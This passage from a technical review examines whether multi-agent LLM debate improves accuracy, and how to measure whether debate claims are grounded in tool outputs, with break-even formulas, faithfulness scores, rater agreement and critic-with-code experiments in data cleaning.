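which is zero when p = f / (f + d). Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives this break-even point on the assumption that d and f stay constant. Above it, debate lowers accuracy, and below it, debate raises accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured both rates, which give these break-even points:

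| | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, math | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73% |
| Llama, math | 10.9% | 8.0% | 42% |
| Ministral, math | 70.0% | 10.7% | 13% |
| Qwen, academic | 12.9% | 18.9% | 59% |
| Llama, academic | 21.4% | 15.8% | 42% |
| Ministral, academic | 14.8% | 17.7% | 54% |

For example, if 30 of 100 Ministral agents start a round of math with the right answer, 21 of them drop it. About 7 of the 70 wrong agents recover, which leaves about 16 right. Stronger agents have more right answers to drop, so a group that starts at 90% gains from a round only if agents fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they drop right ones. A checker that blocked every change from right to wrong would reduce d, the rate at which agents drop right answers, to zero and raise the break-even point to 100%.

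Ferreira and colleagues found a better balance of helpful to harmful changes than Wynn and colleagues did. Agents made a helpful change in 7.6% of cases and a harmful one in 4.0%. These are shares of all cases, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates in the table. If about 80% of the opening answers were right, roughly the accuracy of single agents in that study, agents fixed nearly 40% of their wrong answers and abandoned about 5% of their right ones. The debates corrected errors, but voting on independent answers was at least as accurate.

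Models also change their answers without peer influence, when someone simply asks them to look again. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to grade-school math problems only 74.7% of the time after reviewing its work twice. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

Even so, the majority strongly influences agents' final answers. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave agents logic puzzles. When Gemini 2.5 Flash initially agreed with a wrong majority, it ended up with the right answer 34.4% of the time, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so as little as 3.6% of the time. Agents that initially agreed with a correct majority ended up right over 97% of the time.

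This pull makes agreement after a debate a poor sign of accuracy. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts in a panel of six model judges from 55.4% to 95.3%. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer after debate for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A system that uses disagreement to decide when to call a tool, as DART does, should therefore check for disagreement before the agents debate.

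### Where debate did better

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, found one setting in which debate beat both a single answer and a vote over three samples. On 300 questions that require several linked facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.7% with debate and 40.3% with the vote. Debate generated much more text than the vote under the same limit, so extra computation may explain the gain. Ministral 3 8B did slightly worse with debate on the same questions. On grade-school math, Llama scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with the vote. Ministral scored 79.3% with debate, 74.7% with the vote and 90.7% with a single answer. Hu and colleagues suspect that their sampling settings made Ministral's vote on the math questions unusually weak.

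Llama's gain came from the 74 questions on which the three samples all gave different answers. Debate got 35% of these right, and the vote got 16%. On the other 226 questions, debate did slightly worse than the vote. A vote among three different answers has no majority and amounts to picking one, so taking a few more samples might also have helped.

Ferreira and colleagues also found one significant win, of 2.8 points on academic questions, for teams of four different models with the weakest one duplicated. They tested five kinds of mixed team on four tasks, so one significant result among the 20 comparisons could easily be chance. Debate also appeared to lead on their hardest questions until they noticed that a limit on output length had lowered the vote's score. After they corrected this, there was no significant difference.

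*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* reports the main positive result at comparable compute. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi puts the average gain over the baseline at 2.0 points, based on two comparisons that match compute only approximately. Nguyen and colleagues point out that each agent in that study had its own context, so reading didn't use up the room for reasoning as it did in their own tests. The two findings are therefore compatible, and debate is more likely to help when reading doesn't reduce the room for reasoning.

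Other gains have shrunk in later tests. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, a multi-agent method by Ke and colleagues beat its baselines by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it but trailed by 2.4 points in a later audit. In the mostly skeptical studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, multi-agent systems clearly beat sampled or resource-matched baselines in 35 of 474 comparisons and clearly trailed them in 171.

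Debate produced by far the largest improvement on Wu and colleagues' puzzles. Each puzzle has several characters, each of whom always tells the truth, always lies, or may do either, and the agents must work out each character's type from what the characters say. Teams solved 17.3% of four-character puzzles before debate and 69.3% after it. With eight characters, the share rose from 3.3% to 36.0%.

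Like factoring, these puzzles suit debate because a solution is easier to check than to find. But Wu and colleagues didn't compare debate with a vote that used the same amount of computation. Their procedure also took the agents through each puzzle one character at a time, which could help even an agent working alone. When the agents couldn't agree on a character, a separate supervisor model, such as GPT-5, could break the tie. Tie-breaking can't explain the whole gain, because individual agents' accuracy on the smallest puzzles also rose, from 35.3% to 77.1%. The most useful control to add would be a single agent going through the characters alone.

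### When agents argue but keep their answers

Newer models may have the opposite problem and hardly change their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 survey questions on political and social issues. The groups included versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and a model called Inkling. In the two-member debates, members switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. They ended the debate with their initial option in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. By contrast, at least one agent changed position in 66.7% of Hu and colleagues' debates between Llama agents.

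Qian could easily change how much the members said they agreed. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement with the previous message, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile instructions. But when Qian secretly told one member to oppose the other, its partner switched options in 7.7% of cases, versus 6.4% without the instruction.

The questions have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the members should have changed their minds. Keeping an opinion may also be easier than defending a wrong calculation. Qian suggests that members had little reason to switch because they all had the same prompt and similar knowledge, and recommends giving them different information, environments or tools, but didn't test this.

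Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate without tools among agents that had different information. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the best of four candidates. All five saw the same four facts, which favored a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six other facts, which favored the best candidate. The agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time with debate and 1.0% of the time with a vote that used nearly as many tokens. Both scores were below the 25% expected from random guessing, while a single agent with all the facts scored 92.5%.

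The agents had enough information between them but rarely shared it. Every agent mentioned both of its private facts in only 6.0% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a model that reasons privately before it answers, did even worse in a smaller test. It put 94% of its text into this reasoning and never found the right candidate when the facts were split, though it always did when it had them all. Agents given different tools could fail in the same way if they don't report what the tools return.

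## How to measure whether a debate is grounded

Giving agents tools doesn't guarantee that the tools affect the outcome. An agent can run a search and ignore the results, or quote them but base its answer on something else. A full assessment needs to measure how often agents call a tool, how many of their claims the tool's recorded output supports, whether the final answer changes when that output is withheld or altered, and how many of the supported claims are true.

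### Four measurements of one debate

Suppose three agents debate whether a hotel chain made a profit last year, and one of them can search the chain's published accounts. The transcript contains 40 factual claims. Sixteen of them come directly after a search, and the search results support 12 of those 16. Nine of the 12 are true, while the other three repeat a figure that the company later corrected. A researcher then reruns the debate 20 times without the search results, and the final answer changes in three of the reruns.

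| Measurement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 16 / 40 | 40% |
| Grounding rate | 12 / 40 | 30% |
| Dependence on the output | 3 / 20 | 15% |
| Truth of supported claims | 9 / 12 | 75% |

Tool use is the easiest measure to count but the least informative, because an agent can search and then make a claim that the results don't support. This happened in four of the 16 cases. An agent might, for example, look up revenue and then state a profit.

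The grounding rate is 30% because the denominator includes every claim in the transcript. Including only the 16 claims that follow a search would give 75%, but that would measure how accurately the agents report their searches rather than how much of the debate depends on them.

The 15% for dependence should be compared with reruns that keep the search results, because models often give different answers when they repeat a task. If the answer also changes in three of 20 of those reruns, then removing the results had no visible effect. With only 20 reruns, the 95% interval around 15% is also wide, from about 3% to 38%. The researcher also has to restart the debate from before the first search, because the other agents' later messages may quote the results.

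Withholding the output and altering it test different things. If the agents know from training that the chain made a profit, they will give the same answer without the accounts, even if accounts showing a loss would have changed it. The researcher can check this by replacing the profit in the accounts with a loss and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same under both tests, the tool probably didn't determine it, however often the agents cited the results. Models sometimes ignore correct tool outputs, and a debate can still have a high grounding rate when the agents quote an output and then disregard it.

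Checking whether the supported claims are true requires a source other than the tool's output, in this case the corrected accounts. The 75% is also based on only 12 claims. If 20 of the 28 unsupported claims (71%) are also true, supported claims are hardly more reliable than unsupported ones.

### Three scores for supported claims

Most published scores measure only the share of claims that the evidence supports. A widely used one is the faithfulness score from *RAGAS* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), a set of measures for systems that retrieve documents before they answer. A language model first breaks the answer into short statements. It then receives the retrieved text and decides, for each statement, whether the text supports it. The score is

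F = |V| / |S|,

where S is the set of statements and V is the set of supported ones. If the 40 claims in the hotel debate were a single answer, it would score 0.30. Tool-MAD uses a faithfulness score to steer a debate while it is still running.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, apply much the same fraction to agents that analyze data by writing Python. A model splits each final answer into its smallest standalone claims. For each claim, software picks out the pieces of recorded evidence that share the most numbers, words or exact phrases with it, and a second model call judges whether those pieces are enough to support the claim. The judge must mark missing, contradictory or weak evidence as no support. The grounding rate is

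GR = Σᵢ Σⱼ s(cᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ |Cᵢ|,

where Cᵢ is the set of claims in answer i, and s(cᵢⱼ) is 1 if the evidence supports claim j of that answer and 0 otherwise.

This formula pools all claims before dividing, so answers with more claims count for more. Suppose one answer makes two claims, both supported, and another makes 18, of which nine are supported. The pooled rate is 11/20, or 55%, but the average of the two answers' rates is 75%. Two studies can therefore report different figures for the same outputs if one pools claims and the other averages rates.

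What counts as evidence matters more. For ordinary agents, Jin and colleagues count the agent's whole working record, including its own thoughts. A figure the agent invented while thinking could then count as support for the same figure in its answer.

Their own system, VeriGraph, keeps a graph of claims. In one of their examples, warehouse A has 120 units in stock and sells 30 a day, and a delivery takes six days. The agent computes that stock will run out in four days and attaches that number to a written claim. It adds two more claims the same way, then infers from all three that A should get priority for restocking. The software accepts a claim about data only if it refers to a value that exists in the program. But as Jin and colleagues point out, an agent can still describe a real value misleadingly.

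VeriGraph's grounding rate was 87.6%, and the next highest was 78.5%, for GPT-5.4. The 14-point lead that Jin and colleagues report is over Claude 4.5 Opus, which had a better task score than GPT-5.4 but a lower grounding rate. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because VeriGraph assembles its answer from claims already in the graph, and the judge then looks for support in that same graph. A stricter measure for grounded debate would accept only what the tools returned as support, because external verification excludes the models' own text.

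Shin's Supported Faithfulness Score also measures how closely each claim resembles the evidence. GPT-4o splits the text into N claims. Each claim cᵢ gets the score

sᵢ = max over e in E of [sim(cᵢ, e) × verified(cᵢ, e)],

and the overall score is their average,

SFS = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ.

E is the set of evidence passages. The first factor, sim, is the similarity between the claim and a passage, which software computes by turning both into vectors. The second, verified, is 1 if a separate model finds that the passage implies the claim, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying them prevents a claim from scoring well just because it sounds like the evidence. For example, the claim "the drug raised blood pressure" resembles the passage "the drug lowered blood pressure", but the passage doesn't imply the claim, so the score is zero.

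If the 12 supported claims in the hotel debate have an average similarity of 0.8 to their best passages, the score is 12 × 0.8 / 40, or 0.24. An agent that quotes the accounts word for word would get up to 0.30 for the same facts, so the score rewards copying. It also gives no credit for combining sources. If one passage dates a merger to 2019 and another states that the director left a year later, the claim that the director left in 2020 scores zero because neither passage implies it alone.

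### Why an agent that claims less can score higher

All three scores divide by the number of claims the agent chose to make. An agent that deletes its 28 unsupported claims raises its grounding rate from 30% to 100% without checking anything further. It would also score 100% if it kept one supported claim and deleted the other 39.

Jin and colleagues saw this in one of their own test versions. They normally train VeriGraph first on single steps and then on complete solutions. When they left out the complete solutions, the model learned to attach claims to data but not to answer the questions. The grounding rate rose from 87.6% to 95.0%, while the overall task score fell from 73.7 to 37.8 and the score on questions about tables fell from 73.6 to 6.2.

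Shin's score can also fall when an agent adds good evidence. If two claims score 0.9 each and the agent adds a third, fully supported claim that scores 0.6, the average drops to 0.8. Shin acknowledges this and recommends reporting the number of claims as well.

Another solution is to divide by something the agent can't choose. Shin's evidence utilization rate is the share of the supplied evidence that the output cites,

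EUR = |E cited| / |E|,

so leaving out evidence lowers it. This works when the evidence is a fixed set of documents. It works less well with a search engine, since an agent that runs more searches has more results to cite, and many of them will be irrelevant. The grounding rate corresponds to what statisticians call precision, and the evidence utilization rate to recall. An agent can easily raise either one alone, by saying very little or by citing everything.

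### What debate does to the score

Shin tested 16 methods on 300 scientific claims, using GPT-4o. The task was to decide whether research abstracts support each claim. These are seven of the methods:

| Method | Accuracy | Supported Faithfulness Score |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 58.8% | 0.349 |
| DebateCV, a debate format | 51.7% | 0.200 |
| SocraSynth, a debate format | 48.1% | 0.213 |
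| Debate with retrieval | 49.4% | 0.204 |
| Debate with a majority vote | 53.6% | 0.006 |
| Self-questioning without evidence lookup | 35.3% | 0.308 |
| Self-questioning with evidence lookup | 48.2% | 0.343 |

In Shin's main example, DebateCV, debate did worse than the direct answer on both measures. The score fell by 43%, while accuracy fell by 12%, from 58.8% to about 51.7%. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore make the damage look much smaller.

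The direct answer beat every other method in the table on both measures. Retrieval didn't help debate here, since debate with retrieval scored about the same as SocraSynth. The procedure in the last row, which Shin calls Evidence-Grounded Socratic Reasoning, did raise the score. A model asks a question about the claim, retrieves five passages, and answers from those passages alone, without access to the earlier reasoning. This brought the score back to 98% of the direct answer's, but accuracy stayed more than ten points lower. The score also rewards resemblance to the passages, which text written directly from them will tend to have.

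Shin attributes the recovery to repeated access to evidence. However, self-questioning without any lookup scored 0.308, nearly three quarters of the way from SocraSynth's score to that of the version with lookup. The questioning format seems to account for most of the difference.

The scores from individual rounds support the same conclusion. In SocraSynth, the score fell from 0.156 in round one to 0.125 in round four, as Shin's theorem about information loss would suggest, and then rose slightly to 0.131. But the round-one messages, written before the agents had exchanged any arguments, already scored less than half as high as a direct answer. Most of the deficit therefore seems to come from how models write when asked to argue a side, and a smaller part from information lost during the exchange.

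The effect also depends heavily on the material. On the scientific claims, SocraSynth scored 1.12 standard deviations below the direct answer. On 1,000 claims based on Wikipedia, the gap was 0.09 standard deviations, which is statistically detectable but tiny.

#### Lost grounding or a short answer?

In the table, debate with a majority vote scores only 0.006. Shin found nearly the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.011) and on the Wikipedia claims (0.0004). The output in this condition is a verdict of about 30 characters. Shin calls the result the elimination of reasoning, but such a short verdict contains almost no claims that a passage could support, so it scores close to zero whether the agents studied the evidence carefully or guessed.

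Shin checked whether an output's length affects its score and found a correlation of only −0.02 on the Wikipedia claims. This result helps when comparing longer and shorter explanations, but not when an output contains no explanation.

Two more tests would settle whether the debate or the vote is responsible for the low score. One is to score the agents' last messages before the vote, which would show whether their reasoning still rested on the abstracts. The other is to hold a majority vote among agents that never talk to each other and score its bare verdict in the same way. If that score is also near zero, the vote is responsible. Shin left this kind of vote out of the 16 methods because the theorem doesn't apply to independent samples, but it is the most useful control for interpreting the 0.006.

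A near-zero score still matters to a reader who needs to check the answer, because a verdict alone gives them no reasoning to check. The simple remedy is to publish the verdict with the reasoning of an agent on the winning side.

### Which facts survive discussion

*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of short answers differently. Its framework, DelibTrace, starts with a fixed list of facts and tracks which ones remain in the agents' messages after each round.

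The study used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories on contested issues. For each, GPT-5 broke the background into single facts and marked those that could change how someone judges the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, and the agents talked for three rounds. The agents could not search for more information, so these were ungrounded debates about supplied evidence.

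The retention score compares the set of facts supplied, X, with the set still present, Y:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|.

For the whole group, X is the set of facts that any agent received, and Y is the set of facts that any agent still mentions. If the group starts with ten facts and ends with four of them, the score is 0.4.

By this measure, the groups lost between 21.7% (Qwen 3.5 on moral dilemmas) and more than 72% (GPT-4.1 on news) of the critical facts in three rounds. Wan and colleagues report even larger losses for individual agents, but those figures are less reliable than the group figures because the formula counts learning new facts as a loss. An agent that keeps all five of its own facts and picks up five from others scores 5/10, as if it had lost half.

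Agents drop some facts just by rewriting their answers. To measure this, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents revise their answers three times without reading each other's messages. On the news stories, these agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in full discussion, so the interaction accounts for most of the loss. An agent may still remember a fact it left out to make room for a reply, but a judge or user who sees only the final messages can't use it.

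The facts that survived discussion were more general than those that were lost, averaging 2.73 versus 2.33 on a 1-to-5 scale of abstraction. The remaining facts can all be true and still give the wrong impression. For example, a group might remember that a factory cut its emissions by a third but forget that it also closed for four months.

Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the remaining facts would give a misleading picture of the original issue. It judged that they would in 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories after three rounds, up from about a third after one round. When GPT-5 was given only the facts that every agent still mentioned, the share was around 90% or more from the first round on. A grounding rate would not detect this problem, because every surviving claim still matches the evidence.

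They also tested whether the losses affect judgments, using dilemmas with a clear answer that a single model had judged correctly when it saw the full story. After discussion, the groups got 19.2% of these wrong. Part of that may be chance, because the single model would probably also get some of them wrong on a second attempt.

Telling agents to be stubborn kept their opinions from converging but did little to preserve the facts. On the news stories, a group mixing GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts after three rounds, compared with 35.7% for a mix of three GPT models. Wan and colleagues credit diversity for the improvement. But groups made up of only GPT-4.1, only Gemini 3 or only Qwen 3.5 kept 32%, 65% and 72% when every agent read every other, so the mixed group did about as well as their 56% average.

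### How far to trust the raters

All of these measures require a person or model to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Shin tested how well people agree on this. Ten raters scored 30 Wikipedia items in Korean, and three raters scored 200 scientific items in English. Both groups rated how faithful the reasoning was to the evidence on a five-point scale.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

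κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of raters and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the English raters, P was 0.222 and Pₑ was 0.217, which gives a kappa of about 0.006. The Korean group reached 0.018. All three English raters gave the same score to only 4.5% of the items, when picking scores at random would produce 4%.

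The raters seem to have understood the task very differently. In the Korean group, one gave an average score of 1.97 and another 4.68. One rater found unsupported claims in every item, while another found them in 5% of items.

Raters agreed more when the question was more specific. When the English raters only had to say whether the text contained an unsupported claim, pairwise kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.58. Wan and colleagues report an agreement of 0.789 among annotators who checked whether an agent's message matched the facts it had received. These numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the disagreement comes from asking people to rate a whole argument on a vague scale.

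Two of Shin's raters worked in both languages, and their average scores differed by 0.8 and 1.4 points between languages. Shin takes this as evidence that raters are unstable, but the items changed along with the language, so the raters may have been responding to different material.

Shin planned to test whether the Supported Faithfulness Score agrees with human ratings but dropped the comparison because the ratings were so inconsistent, so the score has no validation against human judgment. As evidence for the score, Shin instead shows that it ranks the methods in the same order whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet splits the text into claims. But this test covered only three methods, and two unrelated rankings of three items match by chance one time in six.

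Models may be better raters than people, but the evidence is limited. Shin gave six models 15 items on which the theory predicts unfaithful reasoning. The models flagged an average of six items, and the human raters flagged none. A model that flagged everything would have scored 15 out of 15, so the test would also need faithful items to show whether models can tell the difference.

#### Panels that judge from the same evidence

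*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested whether several models that discuss a claim can judge its support more reliably than one model. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat acted as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. Each read the same claim and evidence, gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and gave a second verdict. Fixed rules, mainly a majority vote, then determined the panel's decision.

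Across six datasets with 1,950 examples in total, the panel's accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 85.3%. Half of the examples in each dataset were supported, so guessing would achieve 50%. The panel did worst on groups of four claims, which it should accept only if the evidence supports all four. It accepted just 3.8% of the groups that met this condition.

The panel scored between 4.4 points lower and 8.5 points higher than a single judge. But the single judge was GPT-5 mini, a different model, so these gaps don't measure the effect of discussion. When Ji used another reference model on the dataset with the largest gain, the panel scored 1.3 points below it.

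Comparisons within the panel are more informative. On one dataset, agents that could see the previous round's arguments were 4.8 points more accurate than agents that couldn't, so reading the arguments helped. But the second round contained little new, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than those between 0.6 and 0.7.

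The agents also tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the expert's was between 0.67 and 0.93 on every dataset, so these two could outvote the skeptic even where the skeptic's errors were more independent. Rewriting the agents' instructions didn't solve this. In a test of 120 examples, 49 were wrong under the original instructions and all seven alternatives. Ji concludes that such panels probably need different models or different evidence, though the experiments didn't test either.

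Errors like these can badly distort a grounding rate. On one dataset of answers written from retrieved documents, the panel recognized 77% of supported claims but only about 55% of unsupported ones. Suppose a judge with those rates scores the hotel debate and passes every unsupported claim it fails to reject. It would pass about nine of the 12 supported claims and 13 of the 28 unsupported ones. The reported grounding rate would be 55% instead of the true 30%. A study that relies on a model judge should therefore check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand and report both kinds of error.

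### Why support doesn't establish truth

Even a perfect judge of whether evidence supports a claim can only compare the claim with the evidence on record, and that evidence may be wrong, as was the business directory that still listed Lyon.

A true claim can also lack support. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (Li and Song, 2026) uses the question of when the team with the mascot Lou Seal last won the World Series. Answering it takes two steps, first identifying the team as the San Francisco Giants and then finding that they last won in 2014. If the search doesn't return the record of that championship, the answer 2014 is true but unsupported.

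Li and Song prove that no rule that uses only the evidence it has can avoid both rejecting true claims and accepting false ones. Suppose a search returns the same documents in two worlds, and none of them mention a particular claim, which is true in one world and false in the other. A rule that uses only the documents must give the same verdict in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. A better model or a more careful judge can't change this, because the documents don't contain the information needed to tell the two worlds apart.

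They recommend lowering the probability of unsupported answers without ruling them out. If p is the probability that the model initially gives an answer, and E is a penalty for conflict with the evidence or lack of support, the new probability is proportional to

p × e^(−λE),

where λ sets how much the evidence counts. Suppose a model gives 60% to an unsupported answer and 40% to a supported one, with λE equal to 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The unsupported answer falls to 36%. A strict rule that accepts only supported answers would reduce it to zero, which makes sense only if the evidence is complete.

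Li and Song also separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention, and penalize the contradicted claims more. The three scores for supported claims don't make this distinction. In the hotel debate, a claim that the accounts contradict and a claim about something the accounts don't cover would both count as unsupported, although the accounts give the agents a reason to change their minds only about the first.

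Measuring support and measuring truth can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Shin also scored the outputs with FActScore, an older measure of whether individual claims are factually correct. SocraSynth scored 0.59 and the direct answer 0.32, even though SocraSynth's claims had less support in the abstracts. Shin suggests that debate produces fluent text full of correct statements that don't come from the evidence. In the audit of AgenticFinBench, many of the claims without support in the record were also true. Neither score shows whether the agents' answers would have changed if the abstracts had reported the opposite result. Testing that requires rerunning the agents with altered evidence.

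## Experiments with critics that can run code

A critic that can run code harms a debate less than one that has only text. There is less evidence that debate with such a critic works better than a single agent. That evidence comes mainly from the data-cleaning study by Parmar and colleagues and from systems in which agents debate how to write or fix programs.

### The data-cleaning experiment

One copy of a model, the generator, lists operations for cleaning a messy table. The tables typically have 15 rows and eight columns, and each comes with a purpose, such as putting all phone numbers in one format. In each of up to three rounds, another copy of the model, the critic, accepts each operation, rejects it or asks for a change. In the grounded version, the critic can also write short Python programs, which software runs on the table.

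The score is again the share of operations that target existing columns, here with results for a second model, Qwen3 235B:

| | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.814 | 0.907 |
| One agent with code | 0.801 | – |
| Debate, text only | 0.743 | 0.793 |
| Debate, critic with code | 0.817 | 0.930 |
| The same, plus the evidence rule | 0.867 | – |

Text-only debate lowered the scores of both Claude and Qwen, and letting critics run code reversed these drops, though only Claude's drop was statistically significant. The harm also depended on the tasks. On a different set of 50 tasks, Claude lost only 1.6 points in text-only debate, while DeepSeek R1 lost 15.5.

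This score doesn't show whether the operations are the right ones. For Claude's lists from that other set, Parmar and colleagues also carried out the operations and counted the correct cells in the resulting tables. The single agent got 89.4% of cells right and text-only debate got 89.9%, which is nearly the same. The software skipped any operation it couldn't carry out, so an operation on a missing column didn't affect the table. There are no such figures for the critics with code, and those critics may have removed mistakes that wouldn't have affected the cleaned table.

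A missing column is also easy to catch without a critic, so a useful baseline would have been a short script that deletes any operation naming a column the table doesn't have. The script would need almost no compute, and any list with at least one valid operation would then score 1.0.

### Code or the evidence rule?

The best system scored 12.4 points higher than Claude's text-only debate. Code execution accounts for 7.4 of those points, and the other 5.0 came with the evidence rule, under which the generator acts only on objections that cite specific data.

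The rule might also help without code. Parmar and colleagues tried it with text-only critics on 50 tasks, and the best pairing scored 0.807, against 0.780 for a single agent. The difference wasn't significant, and that critic had milder instructions than the one in the table. Nobody can tell whether the last 5.0 points depend on code without a text-only debate that uses the same critic, tasks and rule.

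The rule works by changing what the generator accepts. In text-only debates without it, the critic raised an average of 23.5 objections per task, and the generator agreed with 95.3% of them. Agreeing so often was a poor policy, since 51.9% of the operations the debate added addressed problems that didn't exist in the data. Under the rule, the generator agreed with only 60.3% of objections. The lists also shrank from 13.3 operations to 9.4, slightly fewer than the 10.3 a single agent wrote. As with grounding rates, a score that divides by the number of operations can rise because the agent proposes fewer of them.

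Under the rule, the generator mostly rejected objections without evidence, which would explain why the rule helped. Parmar and colleagues had expected the rule to reduce acceptance evenly across objections. Low compliance by itself does not prevent losses, since Qwen accepted only about 60% of objections without any rule and still lost 11.4 points in text-only debate.

They also conclude that a separate critic is essential, because a single agent that used code to check its own work scored only 0.801. But the debate that scored 0.867 had both a separate critic and the rule, so the critic alone may not explain the difference. With code and no rule, debate led the self-checking agent by only 1.6 points. In a fairer control, the single agent would change its list only where its code had found a specific problem.

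### Finding errors instead of fixing them

Debate did much better than a single agent at finding errors, even without code. Parmar and colleagues planted errors in 100 government tables and asked for a list of the faulty cells. A single Claude agent found 17.2% of the errors, and 27.9% of the cells it listed contained errors. After text-only debate, the figures were 44.1% and 68.5%. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose from 0.191 to 0.465, and debate did better on 80 of the 100 tables.

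Extra sampling doesn't seem to explain this. A vote over five independent lists scored 0.176, no better than a vote over three, because it dropped errors that only one or two of the lists had found. But the five lists used less than half as many tokens as the debate, and having a model merge them instead of taking a vote would be a stronger baseline.

The study's explanation is that the critic removes false alarms. This is incomplete, because deleting cells from a list can't find new errors, and the share of errors found more than doubled. Some of the gain may come from a second look at the table, which a single agent could also take.

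With stricter formatting instructions, debate led the single agent by only 1.4 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini had at first appeared to gain even more, at 31 points, because the scoring software could not read most of the single agent's answers, and 87 of 100 tables scored zero. The stricter instructions raised the single agent's score from 0.078 to 0.374. Qwen and DeepSeek gained 7 to 8 points.

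These critics did not need code because the table was in their prompt and each claim concerned a single cell. Debate also helped Claude repair faulty cells, raising F1 from 0.206 to 0.467. When the answer was a single description of a whole table, debate lowered accuracy from 92% to 77%. Parmar and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic can check each part of the output separately.

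A check that works for one task can give wrong results on another. One critic's checklist included checking whether a proposed value already appeared in the table. When the task was to fill in missing values, this check rejected 66.3% of the valid answers.

### When a critic does more good than harm

Parmar and colleagues summarize these results in a condition that compares the wrong answers a critic helps fix with the right answers it makes wrong. Suppose the generator answers an item correctly with probability p_g, and the critic judges an answer correctly with probability p_c. If the critic catches an error, the generator corrects it with probability p_r.

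A rescue requires that the item is wrong, the critic notices and the repair works. Damage requires that the item is right and the critic objects anyway. If the generator follows every objection and thereby spoils any right item the critic objects to, debate helps when

(1 − p_g) · p_c · p_r > p_g · (1 − p_c).

If the generator accepts only some objections, at the same rate for good and bad ones, the benefit from good objections and the harm from bad ones shrink by the same proportion. The acceptance rate then affects the size of the net gain or loss but not its direction.

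Take Claude's baseline of 0.814 and the value of 0.2 that the study assumes for repairs in open-ended tasks. Out of 1,000 operations, 814 are right and 186 are wrong. A critic that is right 90% of the time catches about 167 of the wrong ones, and the generator repairs 33 of those. But the critic also objects to 81 right ones, so the list gets worse. To break even, the critic has to be right about 96% of the time:

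| Chance that a repair succeeds | Critic accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 81.4% |
| 0.5 | 89.7% |
| 0.2 | 95.6% |

The study also states a simpler rule, that debate helps if and only if the critic is more accurate than the generator. According to the study's inequality, this rule holds only in the first row, where every repair succeeds. Assuming that every repair succeeds is reasonable when the repair is removing a false alarm from a list of errors, but not when it is writing a new cleaning operation.

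#### Does the condition predict the results?

For error detection, the simple rule's prediction is circular. Parmar and colleagues compare the single agent's precision, 0.279, with a critic accuracy of 0.685, and the rule correctly predicts a gain. But 0.685 is the precision after the debate, so it exceeds 0.279 only if debate improved precision.

For data cleaning, the paper sets the text-only critic's accuracy at 0.481, the share of added operations that addressed real problems. This figure measures the quality of new proposals rather than of judgments about existing ones. Using it also greatly overpredicts the harm. With a baseline of 0.814, a repair chance of 0.2 and 95.3% compliance, the formula gives a loss of about 39 points, but the observed loss was seven. The formula gives a seven-point loss only if the critic's accuracy is about 87%. A critic that accurate would be better than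 the generator, so the simple rule would have predicted a gain.

Adding a term for tasks whose operations depend on each other doesn't fix this. The term multiplies the net effect by 1 − ρβ, where ρ measures the dependence and β is the number of other operations that one bad objection spoils. It should make the harm larger, but the study's estimate of β is 1.3, so at full dependence (ρ = 1) the multiplier is −0.3, which turns a predicted loss into a gain.

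The condition has a more basic weakness, which is that p_c stands for two abilities. A critic can miss errors, and it can raise false alarms, and when most items are right, false alarms matter far more. With the same baseline and repair chance, compare these two critics:

| | Errors caught | Right items challenged | Overall accuracy | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough critic | 100% | 10% | 91.9% | −4.4 points |
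| Cautious critic | 30% | 1% | 86.2% | +0.3 points |

The thorough critic makes the list worse even though it is more accurate than the cautious critic, which misses most errors but still improves the list slightly. An evidence rule makes the objections that take effect more like the cautious critic's. Running code does the same if the critic uses it to drop objections that the data don't support.

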